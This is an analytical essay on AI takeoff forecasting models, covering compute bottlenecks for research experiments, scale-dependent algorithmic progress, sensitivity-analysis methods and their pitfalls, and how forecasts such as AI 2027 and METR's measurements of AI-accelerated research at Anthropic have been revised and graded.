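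Better algorithms could relieve the shortage directly. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Labour and experiments then grow together, and the elasticity matters little, as the table of five-year results shows. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a laboratory may also use better algorithms to train a more capable leading model with the same computing power, in which case the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't change. The laboratory could avoid this limit for a while by holding its leading model's capability fixed and training that model with less computing power.

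People also disagree about whether the experiments need to be large. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* surveyed past advances and found that the most important ones took large amounts of computing power to develop and validate. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that the three largest advances in the survey all began at tiny scale. The commenter granted that the versions in use today probably relied on larger experiments, but questioned how much those experiments had added. Measuring an idea's value at the frontier may take much more computing power than finding the idea.

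### Experiments on experiments

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue that little more can be learned from existing data. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much progress each group makes. Randomizing the budgets would separate the effect of computing power from the effects of everything else that grows with a successful company. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones.

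A trial would have to compare budgets that differ greatly to estimate the elasticity. Under the CES function with equal weights, doubling one input raises effort 1.33-fold if the elasticity is 0.5 and 1.46-fold if it is 2, and ordinary differences between research teams would hide that gap. Increasing the input tenfold raises effort 1.8-fold and 4.3-fold respectively, a difference that a trial of reasonable size might detect.

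Ho and Whitfill accept that only a few companies could run such tests at frontier scale. A cheaper trial on small models could measure the elasticity for small-model research, but it would not settle the dispute over near-frontier experiments. One commenter on their essay doubted that the experiments were feasible and preferred to study obstacles to automating real research tasks, such as how much data AI needs to learn them. That research would help predict when AI can replace researchers, but not how much progress would follow.

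Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising both research labour and computing power, using AI labour in place of human labour to save money. AI labour is also the kind that matters for takeoff models. In September 2026, the only evidence they listed on the elasticity was still from Whitfill and Wu, who both co-wrote the paper with Cunningham.

The closest thing to a completed experiment is METR's July 2026 test, in which AI agents worked on training a small language model. Their progress soon levelled off, but METR combined the cost of running the agents with the cost of their experiments, so the plateau doesn't show whether they lacked computing power or good ideas. A trial that gave some agents ten times the experiment budget and others ten times the thinking budget could distinguish between these explanations.

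Meanwhile, theorists have built models without an estimate of how much computing power limits research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) notes that computing power for experiments could be a strong complement to labour, but leaves this out of its model. Its conditions for an intelligence explosion therefore assume that a laboratory never runs short of computing power for experiments.

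### Is a better algorithm worth a fixed amount of computing power?

Writing effective compute as a product, E = C × S, also assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found some evidence for this in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted equations to data on past language models and found that improvements worked almost entirely like a fixed multiplier. They estimated that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

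Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the assumption by training their own models. They started with a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version. They then measured how much more computing power the model needed to reach the same error. For most components, the replacement less than doubled the computing power needed.

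The combined gain was also smaller than the product of the separate gains. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network it replaced. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T. Swapping parts one at a time therefore makes each improvement look more valuable than it was.

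They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. After subtracting an error of 1.9 that no model can remove, they fitted a power law to each:

remaining error = constant × (computing power)^(−a)

The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Because the Transformer's exponent is larger, its advantage (how many times more computing power the LSTM needs to reach the same error) grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the computing power the Transformer uses. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a high error to 29-fold at a lower one. With equal exponents, it would be the same at every scale. Reverting the Transformer's main components to older versions gave an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's, so those refinements behaved much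 more like a fixed multiplier.

The gain from changing how developers divide computing power between model size and training data also depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas instead of measuring it. Extrapolating to a large training run of 2023, they estimated that the two scale-dependent changes and the smaller improvements together made training 3,360 times as efficient as with an LSTM. The two changes accounted for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At small scale, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold.

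Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as a gain of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. The current version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper gives 2.1-fold a year at the frontier, and a 20-fold gain at small scale over the same 11 years works out at 1.3-fold a year. Both pairs of figures contradict the fixed multiplier.

The size of the frontier gain is much less certain than its direction. The experiments stop about five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 training runs, so the estimate of 3,360 comes from extending two power laws far beyond the data. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25 per cent in either direction gives totals ranging from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still match the measurements at the lower end. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers but little time on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs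 might narrow the gap.

The historical record suggested a fixed multiplier because newer algorithms nearly always came with larger training runs, as the computing power behind notable models grew about fourfold a year. Under those conditions, a gain that depends on scale looks much like one that comes with time. Gundlach and colleagues could separate the two because they ran old and new algorithms at the same scales.

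Their result also means that the measured speed of algorithmic progress depends on which older design is used for comparison. If developers invented nothing new and only trained ever larger Transformers of one design, their models' efficiency would appear to improve by about 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with a slightly older kind of Transformer whose disadvantage stays the same as models grow.

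### When the chips stop growing

Cunningham and colleagues accept the result as conclusive evidence against the product form and offer an extreme alternative. With A for algorithmic efficiency and T for training computing, they replace A × T by

capability = min(A, T) × T

so that a better algorithm helps only if there is enough computing power to use it. If the two have grown together, the formulas give the same history:

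| | A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Later | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Today | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| After automated research, with no new chips | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

In the last row, automated research makes AI a hundred times as capable under the product form and adds nothing under the alternative. Nobody thinks the alternative is literally right, and the smaller improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested would help at any scale. But in a takeoff driven by software alone, A would grow much faster than T, and past efficiency gains measured at the frontier probably overstate what that growth would achieve.

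Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* roughly estimates the size of the correction, using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. With computing power growing as it did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With computing power fixed at 10^18 operations, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the fixed-scale progress came from the switch to Transformers, so progress in a typical year without such a breakthrough was even slower.

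The correction matters less for some other uses of the product form. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models whether developers with small budgets catch up with the leaders, uses a single rate for algorithmic and data progress. It argues that adding scale-dependent gains of this kind would not change its results. A takeoff model that continues the past growth of chips and algorithms together also largely avoids the error, because the measured rate already includes the algorithmic gains that came from larger training runs. The error appears when automation speeds up chips or algorithms but not both.

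Even then, the past rate at fixed scale may be a poor guide. Forethought points out that larger training runs may make new groups of algorithms worth using, and that a laboratory with far more computing power than today's could find many of them before it needed more chips. Good ideas may also be easier to notice at large scale. In 2026, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage has become so large.

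Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different algorithms, as university laboratories already do to some extent. If so, the product form could approximate automated research better than it did past research. Randomly assigning computing budgets could test this too, if the trial lasted long enough for researchers with small budgets to change what they were looking for.

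## What can a sensitivity analysis show, and what does it miss?

Most of the numbers in a takeoff model are uncertain, so modellers vary them and see how much the forecast changes. If it changes little, they call the forecast robust. Whether it is robust depends on what they varied, how much they varied it, and what they held fixed.

*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two tasks that are often given the same name. Uncertainty analysis measures how widely a model's output varies. Sensitivity analysis, in the strict sense, measures how much of that variation each input causes, such as 70 per cent from a single input.

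### Four methods and one small equation

Suppose that Y = X1 × X2. Each input is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, and the best guess for both is 0.

The simplest method changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their best guesses. Moving X1 from −1 to 1 while X2 is 0 leaves Y at 0, and so does moving X2 over the same range while X1 is 0, so a modeller who used only this method would conclude that neither input matters.

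Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws both inputs at random. Y now varies between −1 and 1, with a variance of 1/9 and a standard deviation of 1/3. The output is clearly uncertain, but the modeller can't tell from its spread alone which input is responsible.

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', divide the variance among the inputs and their combinations. The first-order index of an input is

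S = (variance of the average Y at each value of the input) / (total variance of Y)

We calculate the first-order index for X1 by fixing X1 at some value, averaging Y over all values of X2, and repeating this for every value of X1. Here the average is always 0, so the index is 0, and the same is true of X2. The two indices add up to 0 instead of 1, which shows that all the variance comes from the interaction between the inputs. Learning X1 exactly could remove all the uncertainty (if X1 turned out to be 0) or triple the variance (if it turned out to be 1), but on average it would leave the variance unchanged.

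The fourth method is to swap the equation. Replacing the product with a sum changes every result:

| | Y = X1 × X2 | Y = X1 + X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Y at the best guess | 0 | 0 |
| Y when only X1 moves, from −1 to 1 | stays at 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Standard deviation in a Monte Carlo simulation | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| First-order index of each input | 0 | 0.5 |
| Share of variance from the interaction | 100% | 0% |

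The first three methods measure how an equation responds to its inputs, whether or not the equation is right. Saltelli and colleagues quote Pilkey and Pilkey-Jarvis's warning that working out a parameter's sensitivity in a wrong model is "a meaningless pursuit". But a modeller can combine the fourth method with the others by treating the choice of equation as another input and having the computer pick an equation at random before each run.

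### How often published analyses fall short

Saltelli and colleagues searched 19 fields for highly cited articles on sensitivity analysis from 2012 to 2017 and kept 280 of them. About a third changed one input at a time, and 41 per cent changed several inputs at once. The rest contained no sensitivity analysis or did not describe it clearly. Changing one input at a time is adequate only for linear models, but the team could confirm that a model was linear in fewer than a tenth of the articles.

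They concluded that 42 per cent of the articles failed to explore the inputs properly. Depending on how one treats the unclear cases, the figure could be as high as 65 per cent, or just over 20 per cent if every model of uncertain type was linear. Even the lowest figure is a poor result for articles that other researchers are likely to copy.

The reviewers explain the failure with geometry. With three inputs, changing one at a time stays inside a sphere that fills about half of the cube of possible combinations. With ten inputs, the sphere fills a quarter of one per cent of the cube. With 33, as in the AI Futures Model, it would fill less than a trillionth. These volumes can exaggerate the problem, though, because a modeller who knows that only three inputs matter needs to explore only the combinations of those three.

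In medicine and economics, the reviewers often found a Monte Carlo simulation alongside a ranking of the inputs made by varying one at a time. The ranking then misses interactions between inputs, even though the simulated spread of outputs includes their effects. The reviewers suspect that some modellers avoid better methods because an accurate spread may be too wide to please whoever asked for the answer. A modeller can narrow the spread by choosing narrower ranges for the inputs.

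### CovidSim's 940 inputs

CovidSim, an epidemic model from Imperial College London, helped turn British policy towards suppressing COVID-19 in spring 2020. It simulates individuals who meet at home, at work, and in schools and universities, and it has 940 inputs. In 2021, computational scientists from Amsterdam, London and Poznań published a test of how uncertainty in those inputs affects the model's predictions. They first varied 60 of the inputs, chosen partly on the advice of CovidSim's developers, and kept the 19 that seemed to matter. They then ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

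The standard deviation of the inputs averaged about 20 per cent of their means. That of predicted deaths was 61 per cent of the mean in the scenario with stricter controls and 39 per cent in the other, so the model magnified the uncertainty about threefold and twofold respectively. A run with every input at its best guess may not be near the middle of the possible results. In the stricter scenario, a single run with the developers' original inputs gave about 9,500 deaths, but the average of the 3,000 runs was almost double that, and a few runs gave five or six times as many.

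The Sobol indices were more reassuring. Three inputs caused about half of the variance in the stricter scenario and two-thirds in the other: the effectiveness of social distancing, the delay before isolating cases, and the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. Interactions between inputs accounted for only about 10 to 20 per cent of the variance, so studying those three inputs more closely would have been a sensible way to improve the forecast.

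But the wide spread still didn't match the recorded deaths well. The simulated epidemic began too slowly in both scenarios, and the stricter one clearly predicted too few deaths. The results also depended heavily on the scenario, which included how contagious the virus was and how full intensive care had to be before restrictions began, so the 19 numbers accounted for only part of the uncertainty about the epidemic. The Imperial team had not claimed that its figures would match the coming months. Its main conclusion, that the country needed several measures at once, could still hold even if the predicted number of deaths was far off.

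### Ten thousand takeoffs

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used the Full Takeoff Model to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the Monte Carlo simulation behind the estimate, which used 10,000 samples. The model's website gives the results under *Monte Carlo analysis*:

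| Percentile | Length of takeoff | Year of full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 2029 |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 2043 |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 2070 |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 2100 or later |

The takeoff column leaves out the 11 per cent of runs that do not reach full automation before 2100. Davidson found that takeoff tends to be slower when human-level AI is harder to build, so the missing runs would probably have had long takeoffs. The 90th percentile is therefore likely to be too low for the full set of runs.

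With every input at its best guess, the model gives a takeoff of five years. Drawing the inputs at random gives a shorter median, partly because of a constraint between them. If human-level AI needs only a little more effective compute than today's AI, the gap between 20 and 100 per cent automation must also be small. Random draws under this constraint give a median takeoff of about four years. Including the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy shortens it to about three.

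Davidson also reports that without the reinforcing loop, when AI automates nothing and only human investment drives progress, the best-guess takeoff lasts about 12 years instead of five. That difference is larger than the one between the median and the 80th percentile in the table. All 10,000 runs include the loop, so their spread doesn't measure how well the equations describe it.

Davidson used judgment to adjust the results for some of the model's limitations, such as sudden advances and delays in deploying AI. The median stayed at three years, but the 10th-to-90th percentile range widened to 0.3–20 years. Widening the range is a sensible response to structural uncertainty, but nobody can check how much is enough. Epoch AI calls its own ranking of which parameters matter most "superficial".

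### When harder tasks make easy tasks easier

One critic of the Full Takeoff Model found a strange result by changing two inputs together. Suppose that a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more training compute than Davidson thought, but does not change the estimate for 20 per cent automation. The model then needs these amounts of training computation, measured in operations with fixed algorithms:

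| Share of tasks automated | Davidson's best guess | Hardest tasks made harder |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |

When the model assumes that the last tasks are harder to automate, its requirement for 5 per cent automation also falls about twelvefold. Investors in the model start spending heavily on AI once it can automate 6 per cent of tasks, so they start about two and a half years sooner. But the difficulty of the last tasks is no reason to think that the first ones are easier.

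The cause is how the code draws the curve between the fixed points. It spaces all the automation levels according to the size of the gap between 20 and 100 per cent, so stretching the upper part of the curve also stretches the lower part. Changing either input alone would have looked reasonable, because a higher requirement for full automation makes every level harder and a wider gap makes every level below 100 per cent easier. The flaw showed only when the critic changed both inputs at once.

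The critic then wrote another curve, which roughly matches the original at Davidson's best guess but keeps the requirements for easy tasks at fixed fractions of the 20 per cent requirement. If one clever trick could take AI from 20 to 100 per cent automation, with the requirement for 20 per cent unchanged, full automation would arrive a little over a year earlier under the original curve and 3.4 years earlier under the critic's. There is no data to support either curve at these levels.

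In the model, widening the gap while holding the requirement for full automation fixed makes takeoff slower and human-level AI earlier. Davidson offered this as a general lesson. The critic replied that evidence for a slow takeoff, such as obstacles to using AI at work, would probably change other inputs too, and could make human-level AI later. This seems right, because changing one input at a time shows what an equation implies if everything else stays the same, but real evidence seldom affects only one input.

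GATE, Epoch AI's later model, reaches human-level AI in 2034 with median parameters. Its range of scenarios is also limited, because changing the parameters can't add a mechanism that the equations leave out. This was Ryan Greenblatt's main objection.

### One change of curve, five years

The AI Futures Project's website has main sliders for the five inputs that most affect its forecasts, and it lets users switch off some features of the model. One especially influential input sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. At a value of 1, the horizon grows exponentially with effective compute, and below 1 it grows superexponentially. According to METR's Thomas Kwa, changing this input alone could move the forecast date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

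Daniel Kokotajlo tried the change in December 2025. Switching from a superexponential to an exponential trend, with the other inputs unchanged, moved the model's median date for automated coding from 2029 to 2034. The date was 2030 with an exponential trend in which horizons doubled about every four months, as they had recently been doing. A website user who set the input to 1 got 2042, so the effect of the change evidently depends on the other settings.

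Kokotajlo was not sure that the other inputs should stay fixed. The model also includes a threshold for the time horizon that full automation of coding requires. Someone who changes their mind about the trend may be interpreting horizons differently and want a different threshold. Swapping one equation at a time therefore has the same weakness as changing one number at a time.

The simpler *AI 2027* model shows how strongly the two choices interact. Start with its 15-minute horizon and first doubling time of 4.5 months, and ignore any speed-up from AI research. With 2,000 working hours in a year, the times to reach the two forecasters' thresholds are:

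| Threshold | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| A month and a half of work (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years of work (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |

Choosing the higher threshold adds 28 months if growth is exponential but only eight if it is superexponential. If all four combinations of curve and threshold are equally likely, the choice of curve accounts for 61 per cent of the variance, the threshold for 29 per cent and their interaction for 10 per cent. An analyst who used only the superexponential curve would wrongly conclude that the threshold hardly matters.

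*AI 2027* gave weight to both exponential and superexponential curves, which was better than assuming one of them but left out every other shape, including titotal's quadexp. A slider that moves from exponential to superexponential growth has the same limit, because it covers only one family of curves.

The project's later revisions also show how much changing the equations can change a forecast. With Lifland's median inputs, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the January 2027 date from the superexponential version of the old model. The project attributes about one year of the difference to new parameter estimates, another to slower growth in staff and computing power, and the other three to changes in the equations, mainly diminishing returns, less help from early AI and the need for experiments. Because the changes interact, these shares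 could have been different if the project had made them in another order, but it thinks better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

### Eight inputs instead of 33

Kwa analysed METR's simpler model with a better method than changing one input while holding the others constant. He fixed each input in turn at a series of values, drew the other seven at random, and recorded the median date at which AI would automate 99 per cent of AI research. These medians are close to what a first-order Sobol index summarises, and they also show the direction of each effect.

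The two inputs that mattered most were β, which sets how quickly research gets harder, and the slowness of automation, which is how much effective compute has to grow to raise the automated share of research. Setting β to 0.9, near the top of its range, moved the median date only to 2034. Slow automation moved it to 2036 only if going from 50 to 73 per cent automation took at least a 37-fold gain in effective compute. Kwa concluded that a date after 2036 would need high values of both inputs.

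The split between labour and computing power made little difference because both inputs grow quickly in this model. This may seem surprising after the dispute over compute bottlenecks, but the result reflects Kwa's schedule for computing power as much as it reflects how research works.

Kwa also compared whole models and found the AI Futures Model's conclusions "fairly robust to simplifications". His version removed superexponential growth, full automation, research taste and substitution between tasks, and still gave very capable AI in the 2030s. This comparison is more informative than another thousand runs of the original model. But both models make the same assumption about how research becomes harder, and both use an S-curve to link effective compute to automation, so their agreement can't test those two equations. Kwa also changed several things at once, and his change to the formula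 that combines labour with computing power moved the date in the opposite direction from the rest, so the overall agreement may hide effects that cancelled out.

### Inputs that never moved

titotal criticised the original *AI 2027* simulations for using a starting horizon of exactly 15 minutes and a reduction of exactly 10 per cent in every run. The two omissions were not equally serious. With Lifland's ten-year threshold and the superexponential curve, the table above gives 37 months. Doubling or halving the starting horizon changes this by less than a month. A reduction of 5 per cent instead of 10 gives 51 months, and one of 15 per cent gives 28. Leaving out the uncertainty about the starting horizon did little harm to this forecast, while leaving out the uncertainty about the reduction made it look much firmer than it was.

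The project varied one doubtful number, but not far enough. Its more elaborate forecast began by predicting when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. The forecasters took 1.5 to be the level of the best human. They fitted an S-curve to past scores and assumed it would level off at 2.0. They also tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 and wrote that this "doesn't change the forecast much".

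Every ceiling in that range is comfortably above 1.5. For an S-curve with a fixed midpoint and steepness k, the time from the midpoint to a score of 1.5 is

t = (1/k) × ln(1.5 / (ceiling − 1.5))

| Ceiling | Time after the midpoint, in units of 1/k |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | 0.7 |
| 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1.75 | 1.8 |
| 1.51 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 or lower | never |

Refitting the curve for each ceiling would change its midpoint and steepness, but could not raise the curve above that ceiling. titotal pointed out that with a limit of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, the fitted curve had almost levelled off already. titotal didn't believe that result either, because scores from the early part of an S-curve provide very little information about where it will end. The forecasters may have had good reasons to expect AI to pass the best human. If so, the forecast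 rested on those reasons, and the test of the ceiling added nothing to them.

Another problem with the test was that the simulations did not use the fitted curve. Instead, each forecaster entered a personal range of dates for reaching the score. The curve gave an 80 per cent range of about a year, from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's own range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland told titotal that the fit had "informed" the estimates, and he has defended adjusting a model's inputs by judgement. Such adjustments are legitimate, but we then learn nothing about the forecast from a sensitivity analysis of the curve.

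The project corrected several of these points. Lifland's revised model, released in June 2025, allowed the 10 per cent reduction to vary, and he agreed to clarify in the write-up that the RE-Bench dates were the forecasters' own. titotal also corrected an earlier claim that the summary left those dates out, because an earlier table had included them. The AI Futures Model forecasts automated coding without RE-Bench.

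Software can also unintentionally limit the range of values tested. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* examines Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which predicts transformative AI from the computing power needed to write scientific text that people cannot distinguish from a human's. The forecast was fairly sensitive to two inputs that rest on judgement: how much more text a human judge needs than an ideal judge to tell the difference, and how long the AI must go undetected. But the online tool stalled when users entered values too far from the originals, so they couldn't see how the forecast behaves at those values.

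### What a claim of robustness should report

Saltelli and colleagues advise modellers to analyse the particular question the model is meant to answer, move the inputs together, and be frank about where the ranges came from. For takeoff models, where the equations are at least as doubtful as the numbers, a claim of robustness should state:

- which conclusion is robust, since a date can be fragile when the order of events is not
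- which inputs varied, over what ranges, and why those ranges
- which inputs and equations stayed fixed
- whether the inputs varied independently, and what links them if not
- how the result changes under rival equations that fit the same data, with the other inputs re-estimated for each
- how many runs the summary leaves out
- the nearest plausible change that would overturn the conclusion

Readers can use the last item most easily. For RE-Bench, the forecasters could have written that the date hardly changes for ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25, gets later without limit as the ceiling falls towards 1.5, and does not exist below 1.5. Readers could then have asked why the ceiling should be above 1.5, the assumption that mattered.

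## How have forecasts from AI takeoff models held up?

Modellers have published forecasts from AI takeoff models since 2023 and have revised them often. Most of the predicted dates are still in the future, so nobody can score them directly, but the revisions show how far new data and changes to the equations each moved the dates. Until November 2026, changes to equations mostly moved the dates later, and new data mostly moved them earlier.

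### Five revisions

The table gives median dates. An "automated coder" is an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecast | Before | After | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, transformative AI | about 2040 | about 2030 | New values for the inputs |
| *AI 2027* horizon model, superhuman coder (Lifland's inputs) | August 2027 | November 2029 | Corrected code and equations |
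| December 2025 model, superhuman coder (Lifland's inputs) | January 2027 | December 2031 | Changed equations |
| April 2026, automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | mid-2028, mid-2030 | New data |
| August 2026, automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | November 2027, January 2030 | New data and new methods |

In its reply to titotal, the AI Futures Project attributed the first change to badly wrong estimates of some key parameters in Davidson's model. In the write-up of its December 2025 model, it said that computing power and algorithms had grown faster than Davidson expected, and gave the updated date as the late 2020s or early 2030s. In both accounts, Davidson's equations stayed the same, and new inputs alone moved the forecast by about ten years.

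The second change came from fixing the model. titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found most of the problems, and the bug in the research-speed formula accounted for nine of the 27 months. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to 30 per cent. Lifland had expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found, and he had partly allowed for them in April 2025 by setting his personal median at 2030, later than any date the model gave him.

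The third change compares single runs at median settings, so its starting date differs from the one in the row above. About three of the five years came from the equation changes described in the previous section. Only 0.6 of a year came from a measurement, the finding that 80 per cent time horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland's old settings implied. This supports the project's view that better modelling mattered more than new evidence.

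In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed the data but kept the equations. It switched to METR's enlarged task set, added three new AI models, and cut the estimated doubling time of horizons from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon needed for an automated coder from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or up to six months of the year and a half by which his median moved. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore affected his forecast both by making the measured trend steeper and by influencing his judgement of the horizon needed.

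### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* contained many checkable predictions about 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave each quantitative prediction a pace, where 1 means reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. OpenAI's valuation shows roughly how this works. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had it reaching $500 billion in June, but it got there in October, so about two months of growth in the scenario took six months in reality.

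Averaged by category, the pace was 58 to 66 per cent, which they summarised as 65. Averaging over single predictions gave a mean of 75 and a median of 84, which they considered a worse guide. The details vary a lot:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, rose from 72 per cent to 74.5 by mid-2025, and the scenario had 85. Other forecasters were too optimistic about this test as well.
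- OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve on the website.
- The speed-up of research by AI was behind, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of where it stood in early 2025.

The third item shows how much a grade depends on what the grader compares with reality. The fourth compares one set of the forecasters' opinions with another.

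If everything in the scenario happens at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of takeoff become 32, and takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they estimated a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030. By July 2026 they put the pace at about 75 per cent, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90 per cent.

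That is a respectable result for such a specific scenario, and much better than most people expected in 2025. But it is little evidence about the equations, because a single pace rescales the whole timeline evenly, while the models behind the scenario differ on whether progress speeds up or slows down. The scenario's most distinctive claims are also about 2027.

### Three anchors for one date

In August the project switched its preferred anchor, the evidence that fixes when AI automates coding, from time horizons to coding uplift. In the simplest version, the gain above 1 keeps doubling at a constant rate:

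months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

With Kokotajlo's uplift of 2 and five-month doubling time, and a required uplift of 20, this gives 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028. Changing one number at a time gives:

| Change | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift needed is 32, the full model's median | September 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.2, the top of METR's trial range | May 2029 |
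| Uplift now is 4, as in Anthropic's staff survey | September 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |

The threshold now matters little, and the uncertainty is now about today's uplift, where the trial and the survey are 20 months apart. I think this is an improvement, because people can measure today's uplift but not the horizon that a future job will require.

Measurements of AI uplift have been poor so far. The five-month doubling time relies on surveys in which Anthropic's staff put their uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. Taken literally, these answers imply that the gain above 1 doubled every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the AI model in the later survey, was unusually far above Anthropic's trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months in deference to other researchers. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an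 earlier Anthropic risk report and thought its staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, citing the sample size, the coarse questions and the survey's framing of them. A constant bias would have a limited effect on the doubling time, as the project points out, but a bias that grew as staff became more enthusiastic would have a larger one.

The third anchor, revenue, can look superexponential even when no company's growth is speeding up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the revenue of frontier AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and the growth rate of a sum of two exponentials always rises towards that of the faster one. Suppose one company starts at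 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, though each company grows at a constant rate. The total can never grow more than tenfold a year, so a forecaster who extrapolated the acceleration would be wrong.

The three methods gave similar dates, but they are not independent. The same people chose the inputs to all three and could see the other answers when choosing. The data also overlap, because Anthropic's engineers used, and its customers paid for, the same coding agents that lengthened time horizons in 2025 and 2026. If that burst of progress was temporary, all three dates are too early. Their agreement is evidence against a blunder in any one method, such as a badly chosen horizon threshold, but little more.

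### METR's study of Anthropic

METR then measured something closer to the feedback loop. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, but they did not have unrestricted access.

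The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95 per cent interval as 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' AI models gave 1.4. To explain the estimate of 1.4, METR suggested that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

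The value of 1.1 lies well outside the interval. The interval accounts for errors in the data under one analysis but not for the choice of analysis, just as Monte Carlo runs that share one equation don't account for the choice of equation.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, while other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check that guess. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

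The AI Futures Project took the findings to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. That is about what one gets by crediting AI with 80 per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9. The same arithmetic with METR's other figures gives:

| Measured pace | AI causes 80% of the rise | AI causes 50% of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 1.95 |

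Mowshowitz says Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR's result of 1.4 for all developers would hardly have surprised him.

### A bend, a jump or a late arrival

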